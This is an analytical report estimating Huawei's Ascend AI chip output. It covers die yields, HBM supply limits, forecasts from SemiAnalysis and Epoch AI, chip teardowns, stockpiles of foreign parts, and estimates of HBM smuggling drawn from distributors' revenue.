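An AI chip needs both working compute dies and working memory, so analysts calculate how many packages each would allow. For the compute dies:

packages = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per package

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that still work after assembly. For the high-bandwidth memory (HBM):

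packages = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package

Estimated output is the smaller of the two results. A more careful estimate also multiplies the memory result by the packaging yield, because a failed package usually wastes its memory along with its dies.

Suppose a foundry delivers 10,000 wafers with 80 dies on each, a quarter of the dies work, each package needs two working dies, and 80% of packages survive assembly. The dies are enough for 80,000 finished packages (10,000 × 80 × 0.25 ÷ 2 × 0.8). If the designer has 400,000 HBM stacks and each package needs eight, the memory is enough for only 40,000 (400,000 ÷ 8 × 0.8). The designer can therefore make 40,000 chips and has to store the spare dies. Doubling the memory would double output, but more wafers would not increase it.

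### Die size and yield

Die yield depends heavily on size. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. If *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die, the share of dies with no defects is:

yield = exp(−*D* × *A*)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which has an area of 137 square millimetres (1.37 square centimetres). Epoch AI assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre (−ln 0.7 ÷ 1.37). The table applies the same defect density to larger dies, and its figures for dies per wafer allow for the space lost around the wafer's edge.

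| Die area (mm²) | Example | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | Kirin 9020 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| 400 | One of the two dies in an Ascend 950 | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| 665 | One of the two dies in an Ascend 910C | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| 800 | A die close to the largest printable size | 12% | 65 | 8 |

At this defect density, a wafer provides enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. The 950's dies are 40% smaller, and the extra chips per wafer help explain why Huawei accepted a new chip that was slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic.

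These yields are based on the assumed 70%, not on measurements of SMIC's production. The formula also counts every die with a defect as unusable, but Huawei sells some 950s with faulty cores switched off, so the real share of usable dies could be well above 35%.

A packager putting two dies side by side can test them first and throw away the bad ones, so the yield isn't squared. Stacking is riskier if the manufacturer bonds whole wafers together before separating the dies, since a good die may end up on top of a bad one. About half of two-layer stacks of the Kirin die would then work (0.7 × 0.7), compared with less than 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei would need far fewer defects, or a way to bond only dies that pass testing, before it could stack large Ascend dies in volume.

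### SemiAnalysis's model

In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis published one of the most detailed production models, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They concluded that a shortage of HBM, not compute dies, would limit production from then on.

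For the compute dies, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative. Huawei was also building its own factories, which could add to the total.

At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC would process 720,000 a year. With the yields in the table and a packaging yield of 80%, each wafer would be enough for about 20 Ascend 950s. The 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would take about 53,000 wafers, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity. If the defect density were twice as high, the same number of chips would take about 21%. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but Huawei could run out of memory long before it used up SMIC's wafers.

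Patel and colleagues calculated that China's 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly obtained before the December 2024 export controls, were enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. They expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, would produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had unlimited HBM.

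A forecast of Chinese chip output based on memory supply also depends on which chip the memory is used in. An Ascend 950DT uses four HBM stacks, so 2 million stacks would be enough for 500,000 of them before packaging losses, twice the number of 910Cs the same supply would allow. However, the 950DT needs faster stacks than the 910C, and CXMT may find these harder to make.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

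Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production according to the memory each chip uses. Its median estimate is 1.5 million chips, equal to about 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e):

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | HBM left over from the 2024 stockpile | 280,000 | 0.79 | 221,000 |
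| 910C | Stockpiled HBM that smuggling in 2025 left unused | 150,000 | 0.79 | 118,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | About 880,000 |

The 950's conversion factor is its 8-bit speed divided by the H100's (1,000 ÷ 1,979). The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's instead (about 780 ÷ 989).

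Half of the total comes from a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs. A plan is weaker evidence than a count of finished chips, although CXMT was making enough of the slower memory for that many chips. The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) also slightly overstates the chips' performance. If all 750,000 performed 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second, like the first 950PR card, Huawei's total would fall to about 805,000 H100e.

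The figure for the 910C depends on how much of the stockpile remained at the start of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, that each held 16 GB, and that 80% of packages worked:

Memory received: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB = 166 million GB

Memory used: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

Memory left: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 910Cs (45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128)

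This result is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for only about 150,000 chips. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to its estimate because smuggled HBM probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, but it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This supports the estimate somewhat, but the model already includes Huawei's reported plan for the 950PR. IDC's shipment counts, a more independent check, show that Huawei shipped 572,000 cards in China in the first half of the year. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more. That is possible because the 950DT was due late in the year, but some chips made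 in 2026 will reach customers in 2027.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with nearly seven times the computing power. Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would be less than 4% of Nvidia's at the median estimate and at most 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals. Uncertainty about smuggling and leftover stock greatly affects the estimated number of Ascends but has little effect on this comparison.

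Huawei does slightly better when measured by memory speed. Together, the 1.5 million chips would have the memory speed of about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's 2026 output has the memory speed of roughly 21 million H100s, so Huawei's total would be 5% to 6% of Nvidia's.

### Output with only Chinese HBM

Because the stockpile will run out and customs officers could stop the smuggling, Epoch AI also estimates how much Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

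Those are rates for the end of each year. A factory that reaches 30,000 wafers a month in December has processed far fewer than 360,000 over the year. Epoch AI also assumes that it takes five months to turn a wafer into finished chips, so wafers that CXMT starts after July mostly become chips in the following year. Together, these adjustments cut Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by a factor of four.

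Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese designers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. Huawei would then have enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs in 2026, or about 121,000 H100e. Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times as large.

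That comparison leaves out the 950PR because the chip has no HBM. If its memory is Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, Chinese memory of all kinds would be enough for 990,000 Ascends in 2026, or about 500,000 H100e. This is about 2% of Nvidia's output, four times the HBM-only estimate. The 950PR is poorly suited to generating text because its memory is slow, but it still adds to the computing power available in China.

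Huawei has since announced a 960PR for the same kind of work. If that chip also uses slower memory, estimates based only on HBM will keep understating Huawei's production. Huawei apparently found a use for slower memory by splitting the work between two types of chip, although Patel and colleagues had thought it was unsuitable for leading language models and for running models at large scale.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

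With only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, compared with almost 100 million for Nvidia. At the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would still produce more than 20 times as much. The gap has two parts, and they move in opposite directions:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
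| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9.1 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

CXMT's expansion would remove most of Nvidia's advantage in memory supply. But by then Nvidia would get much more computing power from each gigabyte, because its chips would be far faster without having proportionally more memory.

Huawei's next chip may worsen the memory bottleneck. A 950DT with 96 GB of memory performs about 21 trillion 4-bit operations per second per gigabyte, while a 960DT with 288 GB performs about 14 trillion. Huawei would therefore get a third less computing power from the same amount of memory by switching to the 960DT. Launching the 960DT earlier gives customers a better chip sooner, but it may not increase Huawei's total output of computing power as long as HBM limits production.

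The 2028 comparison also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, although reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. With 512 GB per chip, the same HBM supply would be enough for half as many Rubin Ultras, and Nvidia's lead would be about half as large.

Epoch AI tested whether smuggling could close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

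Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher. It assumes that Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, still only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. This is an optimistic case for supply, since other estimates put China's total memory capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month. The estimate also relies on invented specifications for the Ascend 980, because Huawei has not published any.

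### How earlier forecasts compare

The lowest forecast for 2025 came from the US government. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to a news report by Colaco. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also reported the figure, along with Kessler's warning that China was catching up quickly. Nimitz Tech's *Hearing 6-12-25* (2025) lists the hearing as being about the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

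McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, used 400,000 as the median case for 2025. McGuire called 800,000 a "very aggressive" assumption and said it was twice the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier, and later figures from IDC and Epoch AI were almost the same.

| Source | Date | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
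|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | No figure |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | At most 300,000, without foreign HBM |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| IDC, shipments in China | 2026 | 812,000 | 572,000 in the first half |

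Stockpiled dies could explain much of the difference between 200,000 and 800,000, because Kessler may have meant only chips with compute dies made in China. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. The 805,000 chips in their estimate would have needed about 1.46 million dies, two for each of the 653,000 910Cs and one for each of the 152,000 910Bs. If SMIC had made enough dies for only 200,000 910Cs, the TSMC stock could have supplied the remaining million or so.

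However, Kessler's quoted testimony does not exclude chips with foreign dies. Patel and colleagues also disputed the estimate of Chinese production, calling the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". They thought SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, if Huawei had enough HBM. If they were right, Kessler had underestimated what SMIC could make as well as leaving out the stockpile.

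IDC may have counted dies. If so, its figure would be equivalent to about 400,000 910Cs, the same as McGuire's median case. SemiAnalysis did not count dies, since its 805,000 units contain about 1.46 million of them.

McGuire seems to have misread SemiAnalysis's estimate or used a different version. The article says SemiAnalysis forecast up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The die figure matches SemiAnalysis's published estimate of 805,000 chips, but the chip figure is close to its forecast for 2026.

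The best estimate for 2025 is therefore around 800,000, but the three sources that give it are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data on wafers and the HBM stockpile.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were less accurate about 2026. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped nearly twice as many cards in the first half of the year as they thought it could make in the whole year from Chinese HBM. Their forecast assumed no smuggling, and Huawei also had more of the stockpile left than they expected. The biggest reason for the gap was probably the 950PR, which needs no HBM. They may still have been right about the supply of Chinese HBM, since Epoch AI later estimated that it was also only enough for about 240,000 chips.

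McGuire's median forecast of 1 million for 2026 now looks low but still possible. Huawei would reach 1 million by shipping about 430,000 cards in the second half, fewer than it shipped in the first half. To reach the high case of 2 million, it would have to ship more than 1.4 million in the second half.

### Foundry capacity in late 2026

Wafers had become harder to get by the end of 2026. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and its factories were running close to full capacity, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028. AI processors might remain scarce even after that.

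SMIC's results are weak evidence about AI chips because they cover all its factories, including many that use much older processes. Zhao attributed the unexpectedly strong quarter partly to controllers and specialty memory chips, which AI systems use alongside their main processors. Stronger evidence of a shortage at 7 nanometres comes from the Economic Observer, which reported that advanced capacity for early 2027 is nearly all taken. Long waits for machines keep SMIC from expanding quickly.

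SMIC's advanced lines can be full even when HBM is short, because SMIC can make phone processors and other companies' chips while Huawei waits for memory. The November 2026 rule also led chip designers that had used TSMC or Samsung to seek wafers in China. These companies have less bargaining power than Huawei, so wafers may now be scarcer than memory for some of them.

Huawei's limit could also shift from HBM to SMIC's capacity if it makes many more 950PRs, which need as much compute silicon as 950DTs but no HBM. Epoch AI assumes HBM will remain the limit through 2028. If wafers or packaging run short first, its projections for Huawei are upper bounds.

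### Conflicting reports on Chinese HBM

CXMT is trying to make HBM3E, the generation of HBM that Nvidia uses in the B300. Reports disagree about how far it has got:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Huxiu, a Chinese business site | Trial production, not officially confirmed |
| 28 October | Reuters | Limited production due within two months; yield of 20% to 30% |
| 25 November | Tom's Hardware | No Chinese maker producing HBM in volume |
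| 3 December | Nomura, a Japanese bank | Yield of about 25% after final testing |
| 5 December | Morgan Stanley | Mass production since November; yield of about 40% |

The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In September, 虎嗅网's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026) described HBM as a remaining weakness even as CXMT began mass production of its most advanced ordinary memory.

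Reuters gave the most detailed account of the product, which Popa (2026) summarised in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. Two people familiar with the matter said CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of them said the memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, than like SK Hynix's HBM3E in tests, and would probably cost more than foreign equivalents. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributed the decision to start production to China's memory shortage. A manufacturer would normally wait for a better yield, but customers who cannot legally buy HBM elsewhere will pay for an expensive product.

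Morgan Stanley's report was more optimistic. According to 林 (2026, *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*), the bank found through its checks that CXMT had started mass production in November and aimed to raise its yield to between 50% and 70% by the second quarter of 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix now achieve about 70%, but their yields were reportedly only 10% to 20% when they started in 2024 (快科技, 2026, *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了*).

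Some of these reports may be compatible. "Mass production" can mean that a factory has started regular deliveries, even in small numbers, so Tom's Hardware could be right that volumes were still low in late November. The yield figures may also refer to different stages. If 40% of stacks worked after assembly and 62.5% of those passed the final test, the final yield would be 25%. *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) gives Nomura's figure as the yield after final testing but does not specify the stage for Morgan Stanley's. Both figures are outside estimates and do not come from CXMT.

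Low yields are common in HBM because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has an 89% chance of working, about 40% of eight-layer stacks work (0.89^8). Raising that to 70% would require a chance of nearly 96% per layer. At 89% per layer, only about a quarter of twelve-layer stacks would work. The lower yield of taller stacks may be why the Atlas 950 uses the 96 GB version of its chip, which Epoch AI thinks has four eight-layer stacks, instead of the 144 GB version with taller stacks.

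For Huawei, the difference between the two banks' estimates is substantial, because a 40% yield gives 60% more working stacks than a 25% yield from the same wafers. Nomura expects CXMT's total capacity to grow from 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026 and about 600,000 in 2030. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 30,000 wafers a month for HBM would be about 9% of the 2026 total, so CXMT could make much more HBM if it gave up some of its ordinary memory production.

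CXMT also needs a plant to stack and package the memory. Its 17.1 billion yuan plant in Shanghai was due in mid-2026 but has been delayed to the end of the year, according to 林. If it were delayed again, CXMT could not immediately turn extra wafers into usable HBM.

Even Morgan Stanley expects a shortage of Chinese HBM3E in 2027. It estimates that there will be enough for about 800,000 AI chips and that more than 80% of the AI chips China ships that year will have to do without it, which implies total shipments of more than 4 million. If Huawei received 70% of the Chinese HBM3E, as Epoch AI assumes, it would have enough for about 560,000 chips, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 for 2026.

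That 2026 estimate now looks doubtful. The 240,000 950DTs would need 960,000 HBM stacks, or 1.2 million allowing for packages that fail. If CXMT was still in trial production in September and began mass production only in November, it could hardly have supplied most of them in time. Yet Huawei had a 950DT cluster running by mid-November, so it had some source of suitable memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, noted that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. 快科技 thinks Huawei has a custom design, separate from CXMT's standard HBM3E. If none of the 240,000 chips were made, Huawei's 2026 production would fall to about 1.26 million chips and 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's.

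## Teardowns, trade data and the foreign parts in Chinese chips

Huawei does not name the company that makes the memory in its newest chips, and few Chinese designers name their foundry. A laboratory can often identify both manufacturers by taking a chip apart. Outsiders also look for signs of foreign supply in the accounts of distributors and equipment makers, in customs records and in satellite images.

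### How a teardown works

In a teardown, a laboratory obtains a chip or a whole server and X-rays the chip package to see how many dies it holds and where they sit. Technicians then open the package, remove the material around the dies and photograph each die under a microscope. Designers and memory makers often leave names, part numbers or dates in the metal layers, and these markings may be enough to identify the memory supplier.

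Identifying the foundry usually takes more work, because the markings on a compute die may name only the designer. Analysts cut through the die and measure its wires and transistors with an electron microscope. Foundries build these structures differently, so analysts can identify the manufacturer by comparing the measurements with those of chips of known origin.

TechInsights, a research firm in Ottawa, used this method on the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that the chip's structure and dimensions matched N+3, an improved version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. Observers had previously guessed at several processes. SemiAnalysis later opened its own laboratory and compared the Pro version of the chip with a MediaTek phone processor that TSMC had made at 6 nanometres.

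A single measurement can make a chipmaking process look better than it is. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reported that the tightest wires in the Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nanometres, closer together than in Intel's most advanced process. But SMIC's process fits 38% fewer transistors than Intel's into the same area.

A teardown can also correct a mistaken belief about who made a chip. When Huawei released its Qingyun L540 laptop, some observers wondered whether SMIC had made the processor. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* concluded with high confidence that TSMC had made it.

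### The Ascend 910B and 910C

In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, four years after TSMC said it had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had received a suspicious order for a similar chip and reported it to the US Commerce Department, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), citing Reuters, said Sophgo had ordered chips identical to the one in the 910B and TSMC had stopped shipping to the company.

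Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US tightened its rules in 2020, according to The Korea Times (2024). That statement could be literally true if Huawei got the dies from another company.

In January 2025 the US government added 16 organisations to the Entity List, made up of Sophgo and related companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gave several reasons, including that the companies "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". The legal standard for a listing is "reasonable cause to believe", so this was an official finding of risk, not a court ruling that Sophgo had supplied Huawei.

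TechInsights (2025) finished its first analyses of the newer 910C in August 2025. The results became public in October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found foreign parts in multiple samples. TSMC had made the compute dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

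The suppliers' replies, as Bloomberg reported them, do not contradict the teardown:

- TSMC said the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip.
- SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions.
- Samsung said it followed US export rules and had no business relationship with the organisations they name.

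Huawei did not respond during a holiday week. All three suppliers could be telling the truth if other companies resold the parts. The teardown could not show when Huawei obtained the parts, so it is not evidence that TSMC was still supplying Huawei in 2025.

### What a few samples can show

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority of both chips, but did not give the number of samples.

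How much teardowns reveal about SMIC's share of production depends on how many chips are opened. Suppose the laboratories opened ten randomly chosen chips and found TSMC dies in all ten. If SMIC had made 26% of the chips, the chance of this result would still be about 5% (0.74^10), so a share of up to roughly a quarter would be hard to rule out. With only three chips, SMIC's share could be as high as 63% by the same standard. In practice, laboratories take the chips they can get rather than a random sample, and several may come from the same production run.

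Teardowns also come late. Huawei was already shipping the 910C in volume when TechInsights' findings became public in October 2025, and by then SMIC may have been making a larger share of the dies.

Huawei's phone suppliers can change quickly. Silicon UK's *Huawei’s Latest Premium Phones Use South Korean Memory Chips* reported that TechInsights found SK Hynix memory in the company's premium phones, but that the Nova 13 Pro, released in October 2024, had memory from the Chinese maker CXMT. James reported that some phones with the same Kirin processor had Samsung memory and others had CXMT memory. A teardown of only one of those phones would have missed one of the suppliers.

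As of early December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of an Ascend 950 or of a recent AI chip from another Chinese maker. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, studied the 950PR's design and measured its arithmetic and memory speed, but such tests cannot identify who made the parts.

Opening a Huawei 950 and measuring one compute die would probably be enough to tell which process SMIC used to make it. Epoch AI believes it was N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips, because a new process with older lithography machines would produce too few working dies of the size those chips need. Huawei began selling the 950PR in the same month. If Epoch AI is right, TechInsights was too pessimistic, perhaps because Huawei had made the dies smaller and could sell ones with some faulty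 cores. SMIC may instead have used an older process.

### The stockpile of TSMC dies

The teardowns led analysts to ask how many foreign parts Huawei had. Patel, Nishball and Xie reported that it got its estimated 2.9 million TSMC dies by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. They calculated that these were enough for 800,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, with two:

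800,000 + (1,050,000 × 2) = 2.9 million dies.

A lower estimate comes from government officials, who told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TrendForce reported that CSIS considered this enough for 1 million 910Cs, and that about 75% of 910Cs completed packaging. If the other 25% failed, 2 million dies would make only 750,000 finished chips.

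The reported payment is consistent with both estimates. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. At about 80 dies of this size per wafer, that makes about 4 million dies. TSMC would have needed a yield of 73% to get 2.9 million working dies, or 50% to get 2 million. Both yields are plausible for a process that TSMC had been running for years.

Estimates of how much SMIC can produce depend on the size of Huawei's die stockpile. SemiAnalysis's production figures imply that the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained at least 1.97 million compute dies. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million could have supplied all of these, with about 400,000 left over. If the stockpile was only 2 million, SMIC must have made roughly half a million of the dies.

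Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stockpile to run out by about June 2026. Huawei was still expected to make several hundred thousand 910Cs that year. Some therefore probably contain TSMC dies and others SMIC dies, and a buyer cannot tell which from the model name alone.

### The stockpile of HBM

Chinese companies had also bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the US controls of December 2024 took full effect. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of them. Samsung shipped about 7 million, more than half of the stockpile, between 2 December, when the US announced the controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance.

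The memory stacks were enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.3 million if a fifth of packages failed. The 910B needs half as much memory, so the stockpile could supply twice as many 910Bs.

The two stockpiles were enough for roughly the same number of 910Cs, since 2.9 million dies can make 1.45 million. But SMIC could make more dies for Huawei, while Chinese companies made almost no HBM in 2025. Analysts therefore began looking for signs that foreign HBM was still reaching China after the controls took effect.

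### Estimating HBM from distributors' revenue

The monthly revenue reports of CoAsia Electronics and Faraday may give a sign of HBM shipments to China. CoAsia distributes Samsung's HBM in Greater China, and Faraday designs chips for other companies. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in early 2025, just after the HBM controls took effect. Epoch AI describes both companies as "allegedly engaged" in smuggling HBM. Patel and colleagues had called the shipments technically allowed when they first described them, and neither source cites a legal finding against either company.

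Epoch AI estimates how much their revenue exceeded its earlier level, treats the excess as payment for HBM and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. It also assumes that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. Suppose the excess came to $100 million:

$100 million ÷ $15 = 6.7 million GB

6.7 million GB × 0.8 = 5.3 million GB for Huawei

5.3 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = about 33,000 Ascend 910Cs

The second 0.8 is the share of packages that work, and 128 GB is the memory in each 910C. On these assumptions, the 150,000 910Cs that Epoch AI attributes to HBM smuggled in 2025 correspond to about $450 million of excess revenue. Its estimate of 80,000 950DTs for 2026, with 96 GB each, corresponds to another $180 million.

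The table shows how the 2025 estimate changes with the price of HBM and the share of the excess that came from selling it:

| Price per GB | 910Cs if all the excess was HBM | 910Cs if half was HBM |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 225,000 | 113,000 |
| $15 | 150,000 | 75,000 |
| $30 | 75,000 | 38,000 |

Epoch AI calls its result "highly speculative" and treats it as a scenario. The filings give total revenue, so analysts have to guess how much of it came from HBM and what the companies would have earned without it. A general rise in memory prices could also increase a distributor's revenue even if it sold no extra HBM.

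The $15 price is probably too low. Epoch AI calls it "very conservative" when estimating the cost of smuggling in 2028. A price that is too low understates that future cost but overstates how much memory a given sum bought. However, the method undercounts memory if any HBM reached China through other companies. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal, but cautioned that smuggling could continue from other sources.

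### Equipment sales, customs records and satellite images

Equipment sales give an earlier signal than chip sales, because a factory buys its machines long before it ships anything. The Dutch company Besi is the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies to a wafer by joining their copper pads. Huawei's plan to stack compute dies depends on this kind of bonding. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

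Besi's total orders reached a record €250 million in that quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of bonding machines ordered more than doubled again. US export controls do not cover these machines, so the sales don't suggest that anyone broke the rules.

China's share of Besi's sales more likely rose because Besi sold more there than because it sold less elsewhere. If Chinese sales had stayed level, sales to other countries would have had to fall by 55% to produce the same change. The Chinese buyers may not have been Huawei's suppliers, because Besi also sells other packaging machines and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses copper bonding in its storage chips. EV Group, whose machines bond whole wafers together, would have the most useful figures for tracking Huawei's plan, but it is private and publishes no accounts.

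Total spending on chipmaking equipment is better evidence of Huawei's ambitions than of its output. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on such equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023, and had become the world's fourth-largest buyer after spending almost nothing in 2022. Patel and colleagues found that many equipment suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. Chinese companies had an incentive to buy before new controls arrived, so some of these machines may have gone into storage.

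Customs statistics give the value of equipment and memory imports by product category and country, but the public totals don't name the factory that receives the goods. They also combine HBM with ordinary memory, so a rise in Chinese memory imports from South Korea might reflect demand for phones or servers. Patel and colleagues thought buyers might have diverted more than $30 billion of imported chipmaking equipment from its stated destination, which would make even detailed records misleading.

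Satellite images can show a factory being built, and sometimes its cooling and power equipment, but not which machines are inside or how many working chips it makes. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that factories they linked to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Epoch AI nonetheless expects Huawei's Ascend 950 chip to rely on SMIC, so new buildings are weak evidence about where current chips come from.

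### Four meanings of "domestic"

Companies and news reports call a chip "domestic" or "Chinese" in at least four senses. The first is that a Chinese company designed it, which is true of every chip in the table below. The 910C is Chinese in this sense even though it used Taiwanese compute dies and South Korean memory.

The second test is whether a factory in China made the compute dies. Export controls alone don't establish this for a particular chip. Samsung was still supplying Baidu's chip business until the new US rule of November 2026, and some other Chinese designers were reportedly still using TSMC, although the Council on Foreign Relations article on China's chip deficit argued that the controls force all production of Chinese AI chips into Chinese factories.

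A chip passes the third test if its memory comes from a Chinese manufacturer. Huawei said the 950PR would use in-house HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. "In-house" means that Huawei designed the memory, but another company may have made it.

*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM, so two chips with the same name could contain memory from different countries. In February 2027, Huawei's researchers will present a conference paper on a custom HBM design whose connection is twice as wide as that of the newest standard, HBM4. The paper will not be evidence that a factory can produce the design in volume.

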